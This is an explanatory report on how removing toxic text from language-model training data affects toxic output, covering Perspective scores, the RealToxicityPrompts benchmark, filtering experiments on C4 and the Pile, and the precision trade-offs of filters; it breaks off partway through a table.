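# Removing Harmful Training Data to Reduce Toxic Outputs, and Why Unlearning It Is Hard

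## Toxic output, how it is measured, and how a model learns it

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large collection of writing, much of it from the web, to produce text one small piece at a time. Some of that writing is abusive, and models trained on it can produce insults, slurs and threats, sometimes when continuing harmless text. Researchers call this toxic output. One common remedy is to remove abusive text from the collection before training. A more recent idea is to erase the effects of that text from a model that has already been trained. Both approaches depend on how training text affects a model's output and on what researchers count as toxic.

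### From training text to output

Developers first break text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually follows, so it is small when that probability was high and very large when it was close to zero. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average loss over the whole collection of training text, called the corpus.

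This procedure does not distinguish text that people would like to see repeated from text that they would not. Suppose that an opening occurs many times in the corpus and that an insult follows it 3% of the time. If the model gives an insult probability q at that point, its average loss on the choice between insult and no insult is −0.03 log q − 0.97 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.03. With natural logarithms, the loss there is about 0.135. At q = 0.001 it is about 0.208, more than 50% higher. Training therefore pushes the model towards the rate of insults in the corpus and penalises a lower rate. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) makes the general point that the training objective rewards imitation of the training text, and internet text includes insults, profanities and threats that people would prefer a model not to imitate. Real models only approach the minimum,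 and they have to generalise from similar openings because few recur word for word.

The model writes by drawing a token at random according to its probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It continues whatever text it receives, and as *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) notes, it will generally not decline a query. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it a little further) on example conversations or on people's preferences between answers. Much of the research on toxicity uses base models because they show what a model learned in pretraining, before any attempt to mask it.

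Filtering means removing text from the training data before the model trains on it. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, describe it as usually the last of three cleaning steps, after developers have discarded low-quality pages and duplicates. Training corpora are too large to filter by hand. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the size of one recent corpus, Nemotron-CC, as 7 trillion tokens. Unlearning means changing a model after training so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, without training it again from the start.

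### What counts as toxic

The usual definition comes from Perspective, a free online service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017 to help websites moderate their comment sections. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably drive someone out of the conversation. The service uses a toxicity classifier, a model that gives any short text a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw trained it on human-labelled comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. A Jigsaw manager told Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used Perspective to test their language models' output and to reduce harmful training data.

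The definition concerns manner, so it leaves out several other worries about language models. A model can show bias without writing a rude sentence, for example by making most doctors "he" and most nurses "she". Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that some biases show up only statistically, over many samples. Dangerous knowledge is a matter of content, and instructions for making a nerve agent can be courteous. Complying with harmful requests is also a separate problem, because it concerns whether an assistant helps the person who asks. A phishing email written on request is usually polite. Hate speech is a narrower category than toxicity, because it attacks people over characteristics such as race or religion, while toxicity includes rudeness of every kind.

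*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) uses "toxic" differently, applying it to web pages in five categories, including self-harm, illegal activities and misinformation. Any comparison of its figures with Perspective's needs a note that the definitions differ.

A Perspective score reflects how certain the classifier is that readers would find a text toxic, not how severe the text is. Welbl and colleagues note that a text scoring 0.7 need not be more severe than one scoring 0.5. A mild but unmistakable insult can score higher than a veiled threat.

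Researchers disagree about whether the score is strictly a probability. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, treat it as one because Jigsaw had calibrated the classifier. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half not, which no real corpus resembles. For example, a score of 0.9 on an even split means odds of 9 to 1 that the text is toxic. In a corpus where 2 texts in 100 are toxic, the same evidence gives odds of 9 × 2/98, or about 0.18, which is a probability of roughly 16%. (This assumes that toxic and harmless texts each have the same distribution of scores in the corpus as in Jigsaw's dataset.) If the objection is right, a count of texts above some threshold may well exceed the number that most readers would call toxic.

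Jigsaw also retrained the classifier from time to time, often without telling anyone. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used Perspective in February 2023 to rescore a set of prompts it had scored before September 2020. The number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was the same. When they rescored the output of 37 models on HELM, a widely used benchmark, the models' ranking also changed. A lower toxicity score in a later paper may therefore be due more to a new classifier than to a better model. Comparisons within a single study do not have this problem if one version of the classifier scored everything.

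According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will shut down after December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues, who found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, have archived its scores for 5.9 million snippets of text, so researchers will still have a fixed reference for old results. Some researchers had already switched to other methods. *TriEval* (2026) uses a language model as the judge, partly because Perspective's scores could change between versions. But nearly all the classic results on toxic training data are reported as Perspective scores.

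### RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman and colleagues published the standard test in 2020. They started with OpenWebText, a corpus of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They split the pages into sentences, scored each with Perspective, and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, for 100,000 in all. Then they cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about a dozen tokens long, as the prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts scored 0.5 or more on their own and count as toxic, while some 77,000 do not. Half of the original sentences came from the toxic side of the scale, but fewer of the prompts are toxic because the offensive part of a sentence usually sits in only one half.

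For each prompt, the model under test writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. It samples them at random, leaving out the least likely tokens at each step, and Perspective scores each continuation without the prompt. Two figures come out of this:

- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts. It describes how bad the worst case tends to be, as far as a certainty score can.
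- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

Both figures depend heavily on the number 25. Suppose that every continuation, whatever the prompt, has a 2.3% chance of being toxic. The chance that all 25 are clean is 0.977^25, or about 0.56, so toxicity probability is about 0.44, even though only 23 continuations in 1,000 are toxic. If the chance per continuation drops to 0.74%, toxicity probability drops to about 0.17. Welbl and colleagues measured these same two toxicity probabilities on non-toxic prompts, 0.44 for a model trained on ordinary web text and 0.17 for one trained on a severely filtered version of it.

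Real prompts vary, so the example only illustrates the metric. If every continuation were toxic for 44% of the prompts and none were toxic for the rest, toxicity probability would still be 0.44, but the average chance of a toxic continuation would be 44%. A toxicity probability of 0.44 is therefore compatible with an average chance per continuation anywhere from 2.3% to 44%. The metric also becomes less sensitive when toxic continuations are common. If all prompts had equal chances, halving the rate per continuation from 20% to 10% would only lower toxicity probability from above 0.99 to 0.93, so a real improvement on toxic prompts could look like almost none.

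Gehman and colleagues tested four models, one of them in two settings. Toxicity probability was 0.44 to 0.60 on non-toxic prompts and 0.82 to 0.90 on toxic ones. With no prompt, every model produced some text with a toxicity score above 0.5 within 100 attempts. Size made little difference on prompted text. On non-toxic prompts, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, had a toxicity probability of 0.50, compared with 0.48 for a version of GPT-2 more than a thousand times smaller. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, attributes this similarity to the toxic web text in the pretraining data of models of all sizes.

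Welbl and colleagues found two weaknesses in the test: 20 tokens are often too few to judge by, and cutting the text at a fixed length can truncate the last word into something the classifier scores as a swearword. The test is still in use. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) scores 20-token continuations with Perspective for base models such as Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) uses some of the hardest original prompts alongside a successor set that covers 17 languages. Newer models can still produce toxic output. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 7B reached a toxicity probability of 98.41% on toxic prompts, while models with explicit fine-tuning did better.

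### How much toxic text there is

Toxic documents are a small minority in the corpora that researchers have measured with Perspective. Gehman and colleagues found that 2.1% of documents in OpenWebText and 4.3% in GPT-2's private training corpus scored 0.5 or more. Welbl and colleagues found that 0.6% did in C4, a cleaned-up selection from the public web archive Common Crawl. All three corpora are old, and developers of current models rarely publish such figures.

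A small share of a large corpus is still a lot of text. C4 has around 366 million documents, so 0.6% is about 2 million. Percentages also don't show how bad some of the material is. GPT-2's training data included at least 4,000 documents that users had shared on r/WhiteRights, a forum that Reddit later banned. OpenAI had tried to keep such material out with a crude blocklist of offensive Reddit forums, but the data was still twice as toxic by Perspective's count as OpenWebText, the open imitation.

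More recently, Mendu and colleagues used the broader definition and had a language model judge a million pages from each of three sources. It classed as toxic 4.1% of the pages from Common Crawl, 2.1% from C4 and 3.9% from FineWeb, a newer corpus. The figure for C4 is more than three times Perspective's, probably mostly because the judge was also looking for pornography, fraud guides and diet advice that amounts to self-harm. Hate and violence alone made up 0.2% to 0.3% of pages in each source, so any figure for the toxic share of web text should come with a definition of what was counted.

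For three models there are figures for the training text and for the output:

| Model | Toxic share of training text | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 9.1% of sampled sentences (books) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2 | 4.3% of documents (web) | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Welbl and colleagues' standard model | 0.6% of documents (C4) | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.87 |

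The order is what one would expect if toxic data made toxic models, but the proportions do not match. Between GPT-2 and the C4 model, the toxic share of the training data falls to a seventh, while toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts barely changes. The gap is wider without any prompt, at 0.33 against 0.16. The table can only suggest a relationship, because these are different models of different sizes and the figure for books counts sentences where the others count documents. Measuring the relationship requires training the same model on the same corpus with and without the toxic part.

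### The argument for removal

*Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) gives an early version of the case for filtering: models acquire toxicity from their pretraining data, so developers need ways to identify such text and remove it. Wang and colleagues build the same expectation into their account of toxicity filtering, whose purpose is to keep models from generating toxic text. Spelled out, and extended to models that have already finished training, the argument has five premises:

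1. Toxic training data causes toxic output.
2. Developers can find that data.
3. Removing it removes the behaviour.
4. The model loses nothing it needs.
5. Developers can also remove, after training, what a model learned from such data.

Some of the early evidence for the causal claim is weaker than it looks. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* relies on a finding it attributes to Gehman and colleagues, that a model trained only on Wikipedia was less toxic than models trained on the wider web. The model they tested, CTRL, was in fact trained on Wikipedia, web text and books together, and a tag at the start of its input steered it towards a particular style. With the Wikipedia tag and no prompt, it was much less toxic, but with non-toxic prompts its toxicity probability was 0.44, against 0.50 with the web tag. The experiment shows that the way a text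 begins can change how toxic a trained model is, but it doesn't show how toxic a model would be if it had never seen the rest of the web. Better reasons to believe the premise are the arithmetic of the loss and the experiments that change the training data while holding the model fixed.

Even if toxic training data causes toxic output, removing that data may not eliminate the output. A model might still form an insult from words it learned in harmless sentences, or copy the tone of a hostile prompt. The word "removes" also makes premise 3 a strong claim. If filtering cuts toxic output to a third, a developer who wanted less of it has succeeded, but the premise as written is still false because some toxic output remains.

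Finding harmful data and removing it without losing anything else are separate goals, and in practice they conflict. A classifier with a lower threshold catches more abuse but also discards more harmless text. Someone could accept that filtering removes harmful data as claimed and still reject it because of what else it removes.

The last premise matters most for models that already exist, since filtering comes too late for them. Gehman and colleagues questioned it in 2020. After they trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 of the least toxic documents they could find, it became less toxic but still produced toxic continuations. They asked whether a language model can ever fully "forget" the toxic part of its pretraining data, and suggested that toxic examples may be more salient to a model than others and so harder to unlearn.

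## How far toxicity falls when toxic text is filtered out

To test whether toxic text makes a model toxic, researchers have to change only the training text and keep the model the same. Gehman and colleagues did this on a small scale in 2020. They trained one copy of GPT-2 further on mild web documents and another on toxic documents from the same corpus. With no prompt, the toxicity probability was 0.33 for the original GPT-2, 0.09 for the copy trained on mild documents, and 0.93 for the copy trained on toxic ones. On non-toxic prompts, the figures were 0.48, 0.23 and 0.77. Both copies started from the same model and were trained the same way, so the difference between them must come from the text.

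Filtering a pretraining corpus is a weaker intervention than that of Gehman and colleagues, who trained a finished model further on text that was all of one kind. Toxic text is spread thinly through a pretraining corpus, and a filter can remove only some of it. Two studies, from 2021 and 2023, measured the effect of filtering by training models from scratch. They are old for this field, and their models, at about 1.5 billion parameters, are now small, but most later work on filtering has measured something other than toxic output.

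### Three thresholds on C4

Welbl and colleagues trained four 1.4-billion-parameter models with the same design and number of training steps. They trained one on all of C4. For the other three, they first removed every document that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, respectively. Only 0.6% of C4's documents score 0.5 or more, so nearly everything these strict filters removed was text that most readers would probably have found harmless.

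They also tried output screening, which leaves the training data unchanged. The model generates up to four versions of each continuation, and a classifier scores them for toxicity. The system returns the first version that scores below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none does. Welbl and colleagues trained a separate classifier so that they would not use Perspective both to select the text and to evaluate it.

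| Model | Documents kept | Toxicity probability, no prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (C4) | 100% | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Filtered at 0.2 | 85% | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Filtered at 0.1 | 57% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Filtered at 0.05 | 22% | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Standard, outputs screened | 100% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Filtered at 0.05, outputs screened | 22% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

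Every filter lowered toxicity, and stricter filters generally lowered it further. Screening the standard model's outputs reduced toxicity more than any of the training filters did, without discarding any documents, and combining the two methods reduced it further still. When Welbl and colleagues added a third method, which steers the model's internal activations away from toxic text as it writes, the figure for toxic prompts stayed at 0.08.

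Screening removes less toxic text than a simple calculation predicts. If every continuation of a toxic prompt were equally likely to be toxic, a toxicity probability of 0.87 would mean a chance of about 7.8% per continuation. Four toxic versions in a row would then be very rare, and a perfect screen would leave about 1 toxic prompt in 1,000 with a toxic continuation among its 25. The measured figure was 31 in 100, so either some prompts produce toxic text almost every time, or the two classifiers often disagree, or both. Screening also doesn't change the model, so anyone who can run the model without the screen gets the original behaviour.

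Welbl and colleagues had people rate 300 continuations for each method. The average human rating fell broadly in step with the average Perspective score, so the improvement is not just an artefact of Perspective. After strong filtering, though, raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic, so some of the remaining toxicity in the table is probably classifier error.

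A second way to measure the effect of filtering is to compare the models' loss on existing text, which requires no sampling. On C4 documents with a toxicity score of 0.5 or more, the strictest filter raised the loss per token from 2.62 to 3.52. On the mildest documents, the loss rose only from 2.30 to 2.47. Since the loss is a negative logarithm, a rise of 0.9 means that the filtered model gives a typical token of toxic text about 41% of the probability that the standard model does (e^−0.9). For mild text the figure is about 84%. Over ten tokens these factors multiply, so the probability falls to roughly 1/8,000 of the standard model's for toxic text and 1/5 for mild text. The filtered model therefore gives a long passage of abuse a far lower probability than the standard model does, but never zero.

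The heaviest filtering made the model much worse at predicting text. Over C4 as a whole, it did about as well as a model less than a third of its size, with 417 million parameters. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, its accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. The loss rose most on text about and by minority groups. But human raters hardly noticed a difference in how grammatical or comprehensible the model's short continuations were. Welbl and colleagues did not train a model on a random 22% of C4, so it is hard to say how much of the general decline comes from losing particular kinds of text and how much from having less text.

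### Five thresholds on two corpora

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each to compare ways of assembling a corpus. They used some of the models to test Perspective filters at five thresholds, from 0.95 down to 0.3. They ran the filters on both C4 and the Pile, a collection from 22 sources that include books, research papers, computer code and chat logs. They also tested a filter that removes every document containing any word from a list of obscene words.

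| Filter | C4 kept | C4, non-toxic prompts | C4, toxic prompts | Pile kept | Pile, non-toxic prompts | Pile, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.42 | 0.85 | 100% | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| 0.95 | 98% | 0.42 | 0.84 | 99% | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.40 | 0.81 | 97% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 86% | 0.35 | 0.71 | 91% | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 76% | 0.30 | 0.65 | 81% | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | 61% | 0.20 | 0.55 | 60% | 0.31 | 0.79 |
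| Word list | 79% | 0.32 | 0.75 | 71% | 0.34 | 0.76 |

On C4, as in the earlier study, the model became less toxic as the filter removed more text. Removing the documents with the highest Perspective toxicity scores, about 2% of the data, made almost no difference. Most of the improvement came from removing documents with middling scores, which are far more numerous and which many readers would not call toxic.

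On the Pile, removing about the same share of the data had a much smaller effect. Toxicity probability on toxic prompts fell only from 0.89 to 0.79, and the crude word list did better than any of the Perspective thresholds. The results also rise and fall between thresholds. Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once because of the cost, so differences of a few points could be chance, but the gap between the corpora looks too large for that. The gap may be because documents in the Pile are on average 2.4 times as long as those in C4, and a single score for a long document can hide an abusive passage, but nobody seems to have tested this.

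The thresholds in the two studies are not comparable. At 0.5, Longpre and colleagues removed 24% of C4, although Welbl and colleagues had found only 0.6% of its documents at or above that score. Much of the difference probably comes from the word list, which C4's creators applied when they built the corpus. Longpre and colleagues started from a version without that filter, and applying it removed 21% of their data. The "standard" model of Welbl and colleagues was therefore trained on data that had already been filtered once, so their study measures the effect of further filtering.

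A separate test used prompts about gender, race and religion and measured the share of individual continuations that scored as toxic. This avoids the distortion from taking the worst of 25. At the 0.3 threshold, that share fell from 3.9% to 1.2% on C4 and from 4.6% to 2.2% on the Pile.

Filtering again made the models worse at other tasks. At the 0.3 threshold on C4, performance on 30 question-answering datasets fell by 2.7 points on average, though Longpre and colleagues note that the smaller amount of training data may be the cause. The models also became worse at recognising toxic text, even after fine-tuning for that task. On the hardest of four test sets, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6. A company that wants one model to both write politely and moderate a forum would have to choose which matters more.

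### Is it the toxic text or just less text?

Removing toxic documents also shrinks the corpus, but two experiments by Longpre and colleagues make it unlikely that the smaller size explains the drop in toxicity.

In the first experiment, they reversed the filter and removed the *least* toxic 8% of C4. Toxicity probability rose from 0.42 to 0.50 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.85 to 0.88 on toxic ones. The rise on non-toxic prompts is surprisingly large. If all those prompts were alike, it would mean about a quarter more toxic continuations, yet removing the harmless text increases the share of toxic text in the remainder by only about a twelfth. With one model per setting, this may be partly chance, but it could also mean that very mild text has a disproportionate effect in keeping a model's output polite.

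The second experiment tested quality filters, which developers use to keep text that resembles Wikipedia, books and other well-edited sources. Longpre and colleagues applied one to C4 at four thresholds, removing between 9% and 54% of the data. The resulting models answered questions better but produced more toxic text, by 7% to 11% on a combined measure. This suggests that training on less data is not enough to reduce toxicity.

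Quality filtering may raise toxicity partly because well-written text can be ruder. In the Pile, books get high quality scores but also contain the most profanity and sexual content, and a model trained without them produced about 6% less toxic text. But the quality score alone cannot explain the result, because removing the *highest*-quality part of C4 also raised toxicity, by about 10%. A developer who applies a toxicity filter and a quality filter to the same corpus may find that the quality filter counteracts the toxicity filter.

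*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) compared removing toxic text with removing the same amount of harmless text, which neither of the experiments above did. Its models were small enough to train in about 30 hours on one graphics processor. The corpus had about 100 million words, and classifiers marked 3.39% of its sentences as toxic or hateful. One model was trained without those sentences and another without an equal number of harmless ones. Both did slightly worse on tests of grammar and general knowledge, by about the same amount. Removing the toxic sentences clearly reduced bias, and removing harmless ones did not reduce it as much. In a third version, a large language model rewrote the toxic sentences in milder words. This reduced bias surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewriting model added its own biases.

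The comparison is well designed, but it measures bias, not toxicity, by counting how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to one that reverses the stereotype. The models are also relatives of an older system called BERT and are very different from the chatbots and base models used in the toxicity tests. The result supports the view that the content of the removed text matters and not just its volume, but establishing this for toxic output would require the same experiment on a model that writes text.

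### A filter that does not look for rude words

All the filters so far use a toxicity score or a list of words. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* describes a different approach, which the AI company Cohere developed in 2021. The researchers write a short "trigger phrase" that sums up the rhetoric they want to remove, such as "Antifa is anti-American." They attach it to an excerpt from the start of each document and use a trained language model to calculate how likely the phrase is to come next. If a hostile slogan fits naturally after a document, the document probably has a similar outlook. They remove documents where the probability is above a chosen threshold.

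Maximum toxicity, measured on 5,000 outputs from each 355-million-parameter model, was 0.93 for the model trained on unfiltered data. Filtering with a word list lowered it to 0.88, and then applying the new filter with four trigger phrases lowered it to 0.78. Each phrase also worked alone, with results from 0.75 to 0.84. One of them, about immigrants taking jobs, contains no insult, yet filtering with it lowered maximum toxicity to 0.77. Since a single phrase could do slightly better than all four together, differences of a few hundredths probably mean little here.

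The results on LAMBADA are more encouraging than those of Welbl and colleagues. Accuracy was 68.0% without filtering, 62.2% with the word list alone and 67.5% with both filters. It is odd that removing more text should restore most of the accuracy lost with the word list. The worst outputs were still toxic, and the models were only about a quarter the size of those in Welbl's and Longpre's studies.

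### The Wikipedia case

The best-known apparent counterexample is the "Wikipedia" model in Gehman and colleagues' tests. It was much less toxic than the other models without a prompt but almost as toxic with one, scoring 0.82 on toxic prompts. If a model trained only on an encyclopedia were this toxic when prompted, removing toxic text from web data would seem almost pointless.

But this was CTRL with a Wikipedia tag in front of its input, and it had been trained on much more than Wikipedia. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019, *CTRL*) trained the model on 140 gigabytes of text, including posts from 45 Reddit forums, the OpenWebText corpus and Amazon reviews. Each stretch of training text began with a tag for its source, so the model learned which style goes with which tag.

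A likely explanation is that, with no prompt, the tag is the model's only clue to what kind of text comes next, and encyclopedia articles seldom contain insults. A prompt taken from a web page adds a second clue, a dozen tokens long, which often doesn't resemble Wikipedia. The model can then draw on everything it learned from Reddit and the wider web. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) supports this reading. In its experiments, putting Wikipedia's web address in front of a model's output made the text less toxic without removing any data, even when the model's training had not included web addresses.

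So the case isn't evidence for or against filtering. A real test would be to train one model on Wikipedia and another on the same amount of general web text, then give both the same hostile prompts. The closest result comes from Longpre and colleagues, who did the reverse and trained a model on the Pile without Wikipedia. That removed only 2% of the data, and in a single run, toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts rose from 0.45 to 0.49, about what one would expect if encyclopedic text slightly reduces toxicity.

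### Newer and larger experiments

Developers still routinely filter training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists the removal of sexually explicit material from the pretraining data among the model's safety measures. But to measure the effect of such filtering, a developer has to train the model again without it, and Longpre and colleagues observed in 2023 that developers rarely document the effects of their choices. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) notes that other open studies of filtering and safety from the same period used models with under 2 billion parameters. Its own models have 6.9 billion, but its filters target dangerous knowledge rather than toxic text.

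The nearest thing to a modern replication is *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), which trained models of 1.7 billion parameters and graded the web text in their corpus for harmfulness. A model trained on only the safest grade complied with harmful requests *more* often than one trained on everything, 43.8% of the time compared with 38.8%. Both models had been through safety training and then a little extra training on mathematics problems, which tends to weaken the effects of safety training. The researchers suggest that a model that has never seen harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. When they added moderately harmful pages rewritten to explain the dangers, compliance fell to 33.6%.

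*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same set-up to compare four base models. The model trained only on safe data was the most likely to complete harmful prompts. But the other three were all trained on rewritten pages and examples of refusals, and none was trained on the raw corpus, so the comparison doesn't show whether filtering is better or worse than doing nothing.

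Both studies measure whether a model helps with something harmful, not how rudely it writes. The same filter could make a model both politer and more willing to help with something harmful. So neither study overturns the older findings, but both are a good reason not to treat lower toxicity as a measure of overall safety. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), which reports on adding text from the forum 4chan to the training data, challenges the older findings more directly.

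Most recent work on toxicity itself has started from models that were already trained. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote a dataset of hate speech in milder language and trained several existing models further on the result. GPT2-XL's toxicity probability fell from 0.42 to 0.18, a drop similar to the one Gehman and colleagues got from similar extra training on GPT-2. Shao, Wang and colleagues present their method as a way to clean pretraining data, but this experiment doesn't show how toxic a model would be if it were trained on the milder text from the start.

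### How much filtering buys

The two large toxicity studies are easier to compare if one looks past the saturation of the metric. On the simplifying assumption that all prompts of one kind are equally likely to draw a toxic continuation, each toxicity probability translates into a rate per continuation:

| Filter | Rate that remains, non-toxic prompts | Rate that remains, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
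| C4 at 0.05 (Welbl and colleagues) | 32% | 27% |
| C4 at 0.3 (Longpre and colleagues) | 41% | 44% |
| The Pile at 0.3 (Longpre and colleagues) | 65% | 71% |

Measured by toxicity probability, filtering C4 at 0.3 seems to help much less on toxic prompts, where the probability falls by about a third, than on non-toxic ones, where it falls by half, but in this estimate the benefit is about equal for both. Its percentages are rough because real prompts differ from one another, but they agree fairly well with the direct count of continuations on C4, where 31% of the original rate remained.

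Toxic training data does cause toxic output, and removing more of it reduces toxic output further. A developer who can do without a large part of the corpus can expect to cut toxic output by half or more, at least in models of this size trained on data like C4. None of the filters brought it close to zero. Even the model trained only on documents scoring below 0.05 produced at least one toxic continuation for 41% of toxic prompts.

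There are several candidate explanations for what remains:

- Filters miss some toxic text, especially when it is veiled or sits inside a long and otherwise harmless document.
- The little that gets through may have an influence out of proportion to its share of the data.
- A model can put an insult together from words it learned in harmless sentences.
- A hostile prompt supplies a tone that the model has learned to continue, whatever it read in training.
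- Some of the continuations that count as toxic are classifier mistakes.

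## What filters miss and what they remove by mistake

The case for removing harmful training data depends on developers being able to find it, but filters miss some toxic text (false negatives) and flag some harmless text (false positives). The false positives matter mainly because they cluster around certain subjects and groups of people rather than being spread randomly across the corpus.

### How a filter decides

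The simplest filter is a word list. C4 used the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was first made to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions, and discarded any document that contained a listed word. This method takes little compute, and each removal is easy to explain. But the list ignores context, so it removes a health page that mentions sex and keeps a politely worded racist essay. Long documents are also more likely to contain a listed word. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) gives C4's size with and without the list. The list removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, so the discarded documents were on average more than three times as long as the rest.

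A trained classifier, such as Perspective, learns from thousands of texts that people have labelled toxic or harmless. It represents each text as a list of numbers and adjusts its internal weights until the toxic examples get high scores and the others low ones. Developers then pick a threshold and discard every text that scores above it. The classifier learns whatever separates the two groups of examples, which may not be what makes a text toxic. If most of the labelled comments containing the word "gay" are insults, the word alone will raise the score. Maini and colleagues trained a classifier on 10,000 expert-labelled examples. They scored each document by two methods and kept the higher score, because they preferred extra false positives to missed harmful text.

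Developers can also have a large language model judge documents, giving it a definition, some guidelines and a few worked examples. This handles context better than a small classifier but takes much more compute. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a project that inserts short comments into training documents, running a small safety classifier over 1.15 trillion tokens took about 579 GPU-hours. Having a language model comment on 102 million documents, about a tenth of a corpus of similar size, would have taken between 10,800 and 1.7 million GPU-hours, depending on the model. Writing a comment takes more compute than giving a verdict, but the model has to read the document either way.

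*CuratorKIT* (2026), a tool for cleaning post-training data, combines a classifier with a language model judge. In its example settings, the classifier accepts any text that scores below 0.1, rejects any that scores above 0.5, and sends only the rest to the judge. This saves money, but the judge can't correct the classifier's confident mistakes because it never receives those texts.

### When the target is rare

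Suppose 1% of a million documents are toxic, and a filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It removes 9,000 toxic documents and 19,800 harmless ones, and leaves 1,000 toxic ones. Its recall, the share of toxic documents it catches, is 90%. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that are toxic, is only 31%, because harmless documents outnumber toxic ones 99 to 1. The toxic share of the corpus still falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000.

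Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. The table adds two more settings for the same corpus, with invented error rates:

| Threshold | Toxic removed | Toxic left | Harmless removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.2%) | 6,000 | 4,000 | 1,980 | 75% |
| Middle (catches 90%, wrongly flags 2%) | 9,000 | 1,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| Low (catches 98%, wrongly flags 10%) | 9,800 | 200 | 99,000 | 9% |

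Going from the middle threshold to the low one removes 800 more toxic documents and 79,200 more harmless ones, or 99 harmless documents for each toxic one.

Precision can be much worse when the target is rarer. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* used a classifier from Maini and colleagues that grades documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe), and 1% of the corpus got a 5. The project then had a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, regrade 975 of the documents that got a 5. It graded 2.7% of them as severe and put 61% in the two most harmless grades. Typical false positives were domain registration records, spam, source code and safety data sheets for chemicals. If the larger model's grades are correct, the severe documents that the classifier found make up about 3 in 10,000 of the corpus. With a target that rare, even the middle filter in the table would be correct for only 1 in 80 of the documents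 it flagged.

The check covered only documents with high grades, so it doesn't show how many severe ones the classifier missed. Counting false negatives is slow because an annotator would have to read about a thousand of the documents left after the middle filter to find one toxic one. The project could accept low precision because it used the grades to choose documents for comment, and an unnecessary comment does little harm. Low precision does more harm when a developer deletes what the classifier flags, because harmless documents are deleted too.

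### Toxic text and text about toxic subjects

Many false positives are texts about abuse, violence or sex that are not themselves abusive. To deal with this, Mendu and colleagues classify web pages as toxic, topical or, if they are neither, safe. Toxic pages, such as racist propaganda or a guide to buying drugs on the dark web, promote harm. Topical pages discuss the same subjects without promoting them. Examples include a history of riots, a news report on a terrorist attack, advice on recovering from an eating disorder, and an article arguing against hate speech.

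Toxic and topical pages share much of their vocabulary, and topical pages are often more common. In C4, 2.8% of pages are topical for hate and violence, and 0.3% are toxic. A filter based only on subject would remove about nine informative pages for every toxic one.

Mendu and colleagues tested how well Perspective and a language-model judge (GPT-4o with a long prompt) tell the groups apart, using 491 web pages labelled by two experts. The judge then labelled 253,000 pages as training data for HarmFormer, a classifier small enough to run on a large corpus.

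| Detector | Whose labels it was tested against | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
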